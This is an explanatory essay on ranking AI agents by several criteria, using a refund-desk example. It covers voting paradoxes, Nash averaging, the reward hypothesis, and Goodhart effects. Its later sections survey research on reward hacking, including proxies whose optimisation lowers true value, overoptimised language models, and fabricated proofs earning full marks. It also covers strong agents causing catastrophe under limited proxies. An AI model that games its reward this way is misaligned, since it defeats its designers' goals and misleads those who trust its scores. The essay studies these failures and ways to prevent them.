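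The shop could avoid cycles by averaging each agent's ranks across the criteria. This method, the Borda count, always produces a ranking, but the order of two agents can then depend on a third. In world history, one of 57 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added Llama-2. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, so it did not change their ranks on accuracy. It was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude-3-Opus's rank on time by one place but not GPT-3.5's. Such shifts dropped Claude-3-Opus from third to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair in 44 of the 57 subjects. Min-max scaling has the same weakness, which let agent S change the winner at the refund desk.

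In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer rule of this kind can solve the problem. His theorem applies when there are at least three agents and at least two criteria, and the rule takes only the criteria's orderings as input. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of orderings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking.
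- Weak Pareto: if every criterion places one agent above another, so does the rule.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two agents depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always decides the order.

Simple rules can meet all but one of the conditions. Majority voting violates only social ordering, and the Borda count violates only independence. If the shop ranked agents by success alone, that criterion would be a dictator. If it ranked them alphabetically, it would violate only weak Pareto.

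### When the criteria line up

Gordienko and colleagues argue that benchmarks don't need universal domain, the requirement that a ranking method handle every possible combination of orderings, because real metrics behave systematically and don't produce every combination. The best-known restriction on these combinations is single-peakedness. It holds if the models can be arranged along a line so that, on each criterion, models rank lower the further they lie on either side of that criterion's best point.

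For example, the exam on human aging compared GPT-3.5 with two versions of GPT-4, called June and November here. On accuracy the order was November, June, GPT-3.5. On time it was GPT-3.5, June, November. On length it was June, GPT-3.5, November. Each criterion puts a different model first, but all three orderings fit a line with November at one end, June in the middle and GPT-3.5 at the other end. June beats each of the others on two of the three criteria, and GPT-3.5 beats November on two, so the overall ranking is June, GPT-3.5, November.

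With an odd number of criteria, this always works. If each criterion's top-ranked model is marked on the line, the model at the middle mark wins. Any model to its left loses to it on every criterion whose top-ranked model is the winner or lies further right, and these criteria are a majority. The same reasoning applies to models on its right. Removing the winner leaves a shorter line, on which the same method gives the runner-up. With only three models, single-peakedness requires that the model in the middle of the line never comes last. In formal logic, each of the three models came last on one criterion, so none of them can be in the middle.

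Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of model set and metric set. It did so for 411 of the 415 combinations that used only accuracy measures, which differ mainly in how much extra text or formatting they allow around a correct answer. It did so for 1,015 of the 3,071 combinations that included time or length. The condition is therefore most common where the criteria already agree and the choice of rule hardly matters.

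Majority voting often works without single-peakedness. Gordienko and colleagues also compared seven classification programs on 80 datasets, using accuracy, training time and prediction time as criteria. None of the datasets was single-peaked, and only four met another of the sufficient conditions that the team tested. Majority voting still produced a full ranking on 40 datasets. On another 21, one program beat every other, but there were cycles among the rest. For 18 of the remaining 19, the team could narrow the field to a shortlist whose members each beat every program outside it.

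A shop that wants to buy one agent needs only a winner, so it can compare the agents in pairs and check whether one beats all the others. Under majority voting, adding a third agent never changes the order of the first two, but it can leave the shop without a winner. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, but adding GPT-3.5 creates a cycle because it beats GPT-4 and loses to Qwen1.5. A vendor in second place would therefore gain from entering another agent that beats the leader and loses to the vendor's own.

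### What a weighted mean assumes

A weighted mean seems to escape Arrow's theorem. It gives each agent a number, so the ranking can't contain a cycle. It also respects dominance, and if the shop fixes the end points of its scales in advance, adding agents doesn't change the order of the others. It can do all this because it uses the size of each difference as well as its direction, and Arrow's independence condition rules out using size.

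In the earlier comparison with equal weights, agent A led agent B by 0.717 to 0.700. If A's success were 0.85 instead of 0.95, B would lead by 0.700 to 0.683, although the agents' order on each indicator would be unchanged. A rule that uses only those orderings would therefore produce the same ranking in both cases.

Weighting the criteria requires assuming that their scales are comparable, since otherwise the weights can't determine how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. Suppose a manager decides that an agent with less than 20% compliance is useless and sets the zero of the compliance scale there. A's compliance falls from 0.40 to 0.25 and B's from 0.70 to 0.625, and B now leads by 0.675 to 0.667. Both scales are reasonable, and the official weights are the same.

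An arithmetic mean needs comparable units but no particular zero, since adding a constant to every agent's compliance raises all the scores equally. A geometric mean needs a fixed zero, since moving it can change the ranking, but the units don't matter because doubling every agent's compliance multiplies all the scores by the same factor. Some criteria support neither kind of mean. Gordienko and colleagues give interpretability as an example of a criterion that may only put models in order. If the shop's graders can say only that one explanation is clearer than another, giving the explanations 1, 2 and 3 points doesn't make the differences in clarity equal.

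### Copied tasks and copied agents

Repeating a test shifts an average in the same way as splitting compliance into several indicators. Suppose the shop tests agents X and Y on missing receipts and on angry customers. X scores 0.9 and 0.5, and Y scores 0.6 and 0.7, so X leads by 0.70 to 0.65. If the shop adds a second test with angry customers and gets the same results, Y leads by 0.67 to 0.63, even though the shop has learned nothing new about either agent.

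*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that adding copies of an agent causes a similar problem when agents compete with each other. In its example, A almost always beats B, B almost always beats C, and C almost always beats A, so all three have the same average result. Adding an exact copy of C gives B another opponent it beats and A another it loses to, so B now has the best average result and A the worst.

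Elo ratings have the same defect. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number and predicts from the difference that player i beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

A player can raise its Elo rating by playing many copies of an opponent it beats. Elo also cannot represent a cycle, because a single number per player implies one order of strength. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

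Their remedy, Nash averaging, sets the weights with an imaginary game. One player picks a mix of agents to get a high score, and the other picks a mix of tasks to keep that score low. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own mix. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Each agent's rating is its average score under the equilibrium mix of tasks.

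For X and Y, the equilibrium puts 40% of the weight on missing receipts and 60% on angry customers. If the shop adds the second test with angry customers, the two copies share the 60% and the ratings don't change. But both agents get a rating of 0.66, because the opponent picks the mix at which neither has an advantage, so the ratings don't help the shop decide which one to buy.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. Human players tied for first place with the best programs, while the usual average favoured the programs. The researchers suggest that the collection contains too many games that suit current programs. This is plausible, but the method's adversarial choice of tasks will tend to favour games on which the programs are weak. They used min-max scaling, so the comparison still depends on which agents are included. They acknowledge that the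 method takes control away from the user and that a tiny change in the data can make its weights jump.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) rejects the idea that copies of tasks should make no difference, because the evaluator then can't give important tasks more weight. It treats each task as a voter who ranks the agents, and applies voting rules to these rankings. Whether copies should count depends on why the task was repeated. If two thirds of the shop's customers are angry, two tests with angry customers out of three represent its business well, and a method that ignores the repetition loses useful information. But if someone added the second test because it was easy to write, the repetition is an accident, and the results table doesn't show which of these happened.

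Voting theory has a counterpart to Nash averaging called the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats by majority on average. In the formal logic cycle, it gives each model a chance of one third. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets two requirements, and that no deterministic rule meets both. The first is, roughly, that if two separate groups of voters would make the same choice, the combined group should too. The second limits the effect of near-identical options. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries that extends them from votes to arbitrary payoffs in two-player games. Later extensions to more players did not always keep the protection against copies, and the paper's own method is designed to restore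 it.

These theoretical defects may matter less in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly different methods reach the right ranking when each test costs money. Elo was consistently reliable. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer voting method, did about as well on artificial data and significantly better on Atari results. At its optimum, this method always ranks an agent first if that agent beats every other. However, the artificial data came from models that start with one true ranking and add random variation for each task. This fairly tests how well a method recovers a true ranking, but it assumes that one exists.

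### When a reward can represent a preference

The criteria so far have scored whole agents. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the designer usually scores each step with a reward, and the agent learns to maximize the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be expressed this way. If he is right, the shop can always reduce what it wants to one number per step.

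A preference among outcomes isn't enough to determine such numbers. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that someone who prefers x to y and y to z may still not know whether to take y for certain or a coin toss between x and z, because an ordering doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Preferences among gambles provide this information. Suppose the shop gives a correct refund a value of 1 and a payment to a fraudster a value of 0. If it is indifferent between passing a case to a human and a gamble with a 90% chance of a correct refund and a 10% chance of paying a fraudster, then passing the case on is worth 0.9.

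Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a reward can represent. Their preferences compare probability distributions over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. They need five axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if the designer weakly prefers A to B and B to C, the designer also weakly prefers A to C.
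3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third distribution C, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

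The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the axioms from completeness to continuity hold exactly when some utility function u represents the preference by its expected value. But that utility belongs to the whole history, so the reward for one step may depend on everything that came before it. Temporal γ-indifference removes this dependence. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold exactly when there is a reward r(t) for each step such that

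u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where h is the rest of the history. If γ is always 1, the value is a plain sum of rewards. If it is 0.9, each later reward counts for a tenth less than the one before.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) stress in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes down a reward accepts these restrictions. Completeness rules out goals that the designer considers incomparable, such as happiness and justice. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. If the shop's manager were indifferent between a politer agent and a more discreet one, a slight improvement in politeness would make the politer agent preferable, but a manager who can't compare the two may still be unable to choose.

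Independence rules out some common attitudes to risk. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a guaranteed one million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of one million from both options in the first choice gives the second, so under independence the preference shouldn't change. Whether these people are making a mistake is an old dispute. But a shop that cares more about avoiding disasters than about average performance may have preferences of this kind, in which case no reward defined on the same outcomes will represent them.

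### A goal that no stepwise reward expresses

The restrictions can exclude ordinary goals. Suppose half of the shop's customers live in the north and half in the south, and the agent can refund them by card (action 1) or by voucher (action 2). Its choice doesn't affect which customer writes next. The shop accepts either method but wants the agent to treat both regions alike.

Let J(ij) be the average reward of a policy that takes action i in the north and action j in the south, and let r(N, i) and r(S, j) be the rewards for those choices. Then

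J(ij) = ½ r(N, i) + ½ r(S, j).

Adding the two policies that treat the regions alike gives

J(11) + J(22) = ½ [r(N, 1) + r(S, 1) + r(N, 2) + r(S, 2)].

The two policies that treat them differently use the same four rewards, each once, so

J(11) + J(22) = J(12) + J(21).

If both equal policies scored higher than both unequal ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which no choice of rewards can achieve. Dividing the customers unevenly between the regions wouldn't help, because the terms would still match.

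This example reverses one from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states. The paper's other example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In both cases, a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, cannot make all the acceptable policies best without also making others best. The researchers also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, and in nearly all the settings they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

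Abel and colleagues give an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. The method requires the designer to know the environment. A goal may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

Which axiom the refund desk violates depends on what counts as a history. If each conversation is a separate history, the shop's preference for equal treatment violates independence, because the shop prefers to give northern customers whichever southern customers get, card refunds or vouchers. If a history covers many conversations, the shop's preference can satisfy independence, but then it violates temporal γ-indifference, because the best way to treat the next customer depends on what earlier customers received.

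There are two natural solutions. One is to let the reward depend on past events. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a preference for different actions in two states and finds that reward machines, which keep track of selected past events, can express it. The other is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state, some set of rewards can characterise it. The shop could calculate the share of vouchers in the north minus the share in the south, and the reverse, and require that neither result be negative.

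This limits rewards for single steps more than it limits composite scores. A shop that scores an agent from a month of logs can add an indicator for the difference between regions. Training the agent is harder, because the shop then has to divide that monthly score among individual conversations.

### Criteria that do not trade off

Continuity excludes goals in which no amount of one good makes up for a loss of another. Suppose the shop will not accept any extra risk of leaking customers' card details, however much the service improves. Even a tiny chance of a leak then makes a gamble between excellent service and a leak worse than mediocre service without a leak, so no such gamble is exactly as good as the mediocre service.

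Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that a preference satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, can be represented by a list of numbers instead of a single utility. The lists are compared as in alphabetical order, so the second number matters only when the first is tied. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to agents that act step by step. It adds a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of one particular disaster makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Two numbers are then enough, because the agent first maximises the probability of avoiding the disaster and then uses expected reward to choose among equally safe policies.

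For a fixed list of agents, the shop can reproduce such an order by putting a large enough weight on avoiding leaks. Suppose agent E leaks card details in 1 of 1,000 conversations and has a service score of 0.5, while F leaks in 2 of 1,000 and scores 0.9. If the shop multiplies the share of conversations without a leak by more than 400 and adds the service score, E ranks first. If the shop then adds agent G, which leaks in 1.1 of 1,000 conversations and also scores 0.9, the weight must exceed 4,000 to keep E ahead. Since the next agent could come even closer to E's leak rate, no finite weight preserves the order for every possible entrant.

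Under a strict order of priorities that puts safety first, service almost never affects the ranking, because measured leak rates are almost never exactly equal. A difference of one leak in a million conversations, which may be pure chance, would outweigh any difference in service. Ignoring small differences in safety avoids this, but it can bring back the cycles. Suppose three agents avoid leaks in 99.0%, 98.5% and 98.0% of test conversations designed to provoke them, and have service scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the shop ignores safety gaps of up to 0.7 percentage points, the middle agent beats the safest on service, and the least safe beats the middle one. But the safest beats the least safe, because the gap between them is a full percentage point.

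The shop can break the cycle by measuring every gap from the safest agent on the list. The middle agent then ranks first, the safest second and the least safe third. But if the vendor withdraws the safest agent, the shop must measure from the middle agent instead. The least safe agent then falls within the permitted gap and ranks first because its service is better.

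## Why raising an imperfect score can lower the true value

Random noise makes the winning agent's score too high, but the shop still gets a good agent. Suppose it tests 100 refund agents, and each score is the agent's true value plus noise, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring agent will score about 3.55 and have a true value of about 1.77. An agent picked at random would have an average true value of 0, and one picked by a perfect test would average about 2.51.

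Selection can fail, however, when the errors have a different shape, or when they depend on how good the agent is.

### Rare but very large errors

Suppose half the agents are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1. The shop accepts every agent that scores above 3, so a good agent needs an error above 2 to be accepted and a bad agent needs one above 4. With the same normally distributed errors as before, accepted good agents outnumber accepted bad ones by about 700 to 1.

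Now suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. Good agents then pass with a probability of 1/4 and bad ones with 1/16, so 80% of the accepted agents are good. If the shop raises the cutoff to 9, the probabilities fall to 1/64 and 1/100, and the share of good agents falls to 61%. At a cutoff of 99, the share is 51%, barely better than choosing at random, because almost every accepted agent passed through a huge error and a difference of 2 points in true value barely changes the chance of passing.

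These errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the accepted agents returns to the population average as the cutoff rises. (The proof needs a condition slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness.) If the independent errors instead have a very light tail, as normal noise does, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. "Catastrophic" in the title means that the selection achieves nothing, leaving the shop no worse off than if it had picked agents at random.

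A score between 0 and 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, but its errors can behave similarly in practice. Suppose agents usually score around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a bug in the test gives full marks to one agent in a thousand. Such an agent scores ten standard deviations above average. Selecting the top scorer from 10,000 candidates will almost certainly pick one of these agents, whereas selecting from ten probably won't.

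### Errors that depend on the agent's quality

At a refund desk, it is doubtful that the score's error is independent of the agent's true value. Customers who give up count as closed cases, and more customers give up on bad agents, so the score inflates the ratings of bad agents more than those of good ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases without assuming independence.

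In one case, the true value and the error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b. The expected true value of agents above a high cutoff m is then approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m.

The expected true value keeps rising with the cutoff, even when the covariance c is negative and the errors favour bad agents. At a given cutoff, a negative covariance raises the expected true value, because an agent has to be very good to score highly in spite of it. But a negative covariance also makes high scores rarer, which matters because a shop usually hires a fixed number of agents, not everyone above a certain score. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the top 1% of agents by score have an expected true value of about 2.2 when c is zero, but only about 1.9 when c is −0.4.

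Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because true value keeps improving even though its correlation with the score shrinks towards zero among the accepted agents. The 100 refund agents show the same pattern. The correlation is 0.71 across the whole population and about 0.31 among agents that score above 3, yet those agents have an average true value of about 1.75. A designer who sees the correlation disappear near the top of a leaderboard therefore can't conclude that selection has stopped working, because the score may only have stopped distinguishing between the best agents.

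In the other case, the error has heavy tails and depends on the true value. The true value is never negative and averages 1, and very large errors are likely only when it is close to 0. Raising the cutoff m then selects the worst agents, and their expected true value falls towards zero, for example in proportion to 1/m². A lighter tail makes it fall faster, because an error of the same size then requires an even worse agent.

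*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives an even worse case, in which selecting for higher scores lowers the expected true value without limit. The errors have an average of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, and only the thickness of their tail varies. Checking the average and spread of the scoring errors would therefore not reveal the problem.

### Hackable pairs

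Because training can produce policies that nobody has tested, the designer would like to know whether any change at all could raise the score and lower the true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, stated the condition for a hackable proxy formally. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected total under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

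J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Both inequalities are strict, so a proxy that merely fails to distinguish two policies is still safe.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms and receives a fixed reward for each room it cleans. The table lists four pairs of true and proxy rewards for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, in that order.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | A pair in the wrong order |
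|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom beat kitchen alone |

Leaving only the kitchen out of the proxy does no harm, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. If the owner also leaves out the bedroom, the proxy ranks the attic above the two omitted rooms, even though together they are worth more. Giving all three rooms equal proxy rewards is safe as long as any two rooms together are worth at least as much as any one. Suppose the true rewards are instead 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth 2. Equal proxy rewards are then safe, because the two least valuable rooms are worth 2.5 together. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning those two rooms above cleaning the kitchen. A difference of one point in the kitchen's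 value changes the result, so a designer who knows the true rewards only roughly can't tell whether equal proxy rewards are safe.

Even the safe proxies are safe only if the robot makes definite choices. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1 and 1, and the proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic and cleans nothing else, it earns 0.5 on average on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 in truth, so the proxy ranks the coin toss higher even though its true value is lower. The other safe proxy also fails, because always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom 40% of the time earns 1.4 on the proxy and 1.6 in truth, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 on the proxy and 2 in truth.

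A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it orders policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

Raising an imperfect score can lower the true value because expected reward is linear in visit counts. A policy's visit counts record how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less if there is discounting. Its expected total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Suppose a refund agent checks the receipt in a share x of its conversations and explains its decision in a share y. The proxy is 2x + y and the true value is x + 2y. If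 the agent checks receipts one percentage point more often and explains its decisions one point less often, the proxy rises by 0.01 and the true value falls by 0.01. A policy can mix its actions in any proportion, so it can nearly always make a small change like this. The only exceptions are when the two rewards increase in the same direction or one of them is constant.

Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also holds for all policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score, and for policies that act almost deterministically, because both sets still leave room to change a policy slightly in every direction.

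The result is different for a finite list of policies, because there are gaps between them. For any true reward and any finite list whose policies don't all have the same visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not order the policies exactly as the true reward does. Gradually changing the true reward until some pair of policies ties, just before they would swap places, produces such a proxy. It ranks those two policies equally but doesn't reverse the order of any pair. With a continuous range of policies, some other pair would already have swapped by then.

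The shop's shortlist of agents is finite, so a safe simplified score exists for it. But the shop can't identify that score without knowing the true order, and adding one agent to the list can make the score unsafe. There may also be little to simplify. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce 12 of the 24 orderings of these policies, and in each of the 12, a simpler reward can make only one pair of policies equal without making all four equal.

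Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the misordered policies differ by a negligible amount, or if no training process would ever find them. It also counts as hackable if it gives a low score to a policy with a high true value. Such a policy is usually harmless, since training is unlikely to find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. They suggest ignoring small losses of true value, or weighting each misordered pair by the chance of encountering it. So the theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking for nearly every proxy, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong.

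### How training turns in the wrong direction

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often raising an imperfect score lowers the true value in small artificial environments, and explained the pattern with geometry. Like Braganza, they describe the mismatch between proxy and goal as an angle, but theirs can be calculated from the two reward functions. They treat each reward as an arrow in the space of visit counts, remove the part that no policy can affect, and measure the angle between what remains. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

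The visit counts of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies. Training moves the policy through this solid in whichever available direction raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, the policy can move straight in the proxy reward's direction, which also raises the true value if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is below 90°. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true value.

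Suppose x and y are how often an agent takes two actions, and every policy must satisfy 2x + y ≤ 10. (A fixed number of working hours could impose such a limit.) The proxy is x and the true value is x + y, which puts the two arrows 45° apart. An agent that starts at x = 1 and y = 2 has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 3. Training raises x and leaves y alone until the agent reaches the limit at x = 4, where the proxy score is 4 and the true value is 6. From there, each further unit of x lowers y by two, so the true value falls by one. Training ends at x = 5 and y = 0, where the proxy score has risen to 5 and the true value has fallen to 5.

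Each time the path reaches a new face, the proxy gains less per unit of distance than before. In the example, the gain drops from 1 to about 0.45. Karwowski and colleagues show that this slowing makes a fall in the true value more likely as training continues. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely.

One set of experiments measured how often such falls occur in randomly generated grid worlds, trees and other random environments of many sizes. Each environment had two random reward functions. One was the true reward, and blending the two in different proportions produced ten proxies at increasing distances from it. In 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, the true reward fell from its peak before training reached full strength. This figure depends on the mix of environments and proxies, and it counts every fall, however small. It shows that the effect occurs without any deliberate exploit or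 badly designed reward, but it is weak evidence about the risk for a particular commercial agent.

### Stopping before the fall

The same geometry shows when to stop training. If the designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the example, θ is 45° and the arrow has length 1, so the threshold is about 0.71. The gain is 1 on the first stretch and 0.45 along the limit, so training stops when the agent reaches the limit, where its true value peaks at 6.

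When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule to all their experiments, it prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it has to protect against every true reward within the angle. If the true value in the example were x − y, which is also 45° from the proxy, it would rise from −1 to 2 and then to 5 along the limit, so stopping early, at 2, would lose 3 points. The losses were smaller when the angle was small, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

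The rule also requires a reliable estimate of θ. If the true angle is larger than the estimate, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the agent does as badly as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true value. A shop that can obtain such judgements could also use them to rank the agents directly, at least when the list is short.

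The condition behind the rule also applies to comparing two agents on a list, if the score is an expected reward. If agent B leads agent A, some true reward within the angle θ reverses their order exactly when B's lead, divided by the distance between their visit counts, is below the same threshold. A small lead can therefore be trustworthy if the two agents behave almost alike, but agents that behave very differently need a larger one. Published rankings usually report the lead but not the distance between visit counts.

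### Measurements on language models

The best-known measurements of this effect in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 OpenAI study that used the GPT-3 family. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

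They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as the shop picks the best of 100 agents. To measure how far each method had moved the model's answers from the starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

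R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gain is gone. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies lowered β, so the gold score declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. In a post about best-of-n sampling, OpenAI also reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats (units of information based on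 natural logarithms) before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 answers to reach the same divergence. The two methods' divergences aren't fully comparable, however, because reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence for the same effect.

Noise like that in the example of 100 agents can't explain these curves, because with noise alone the gold score would always rise with the proxy. The researchers attributed the decline mainly to the extremal effect, since optimisation moves the answers away from the proxy's training data. Their experiment defined the gold model's score as the truth, so it left out the errors of human raters, who can prefer an answer that only looks right.

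Kwa and colleagues later tested whether heavy-tailed errors could explain the decline. They scored tens of thousands of text sequences with two open reward models and searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, with one ambiguous result on random text. The search found a sequence that scored 2.24, well above the 0.33 or so of ordinary answers but far below the extreme values a heavy tail would produce. They infer that the errors are probably light-tailed but not independent of the true value. If this also holds for the reward models of 2022, dependence is a more likely cause of the decline than a few huge errors. They also proved that a penalty for departing from the starting policy gives no protection if errors are heavy-tailed, and they warn that future rewards may have such errors.

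*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more recent work, offers a broader explanation called the proxy compression hypothesis. A reward compresses many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number, so very different answers can receive the same reward. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may both earn full marks, and training will tend towards the fabricated one if it is easier to produce. The hypothesis also covers automatic checks of final answers, which look more objective than human ratings but ignore how the model reached those answers. It fits the curves from 2022, but so does the extremal effect, and the hypothesis doesn't predict where a given curve will peak.

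### The same score for a stronger agent

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a limited proxy can help when the agent is weak but do great harm when it is strong. In their model, the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns anything about its environment, and the proxy reward depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. A fully capable agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

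They compare this agent with two others. One follows a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor. It is useless but does little damage. The other is highly capable but pursues an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold V between the values these two agents achieve.

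Avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward. In bits, this is at least

(1/p) · [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))].

Here ε is roughly the true value that the agent with the arbitrary goal would achieve, plus an allowance for its variability, and p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome it tries for. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the environment will allow. If each acceptable outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the proxy has to identify about a million of them before one is likely to be available.

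For example, with V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which four million yes-or-no judgements could in principle supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger quantities for an agent that maintains a company's software. They say that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish these larger figures.

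The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences are related. For example, a shop that dislikes refunding a television to a fraudster will also dislike refunding a radio to one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, where outcomes in the same group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. They argue that the amount of information required would still be very large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can achieve.

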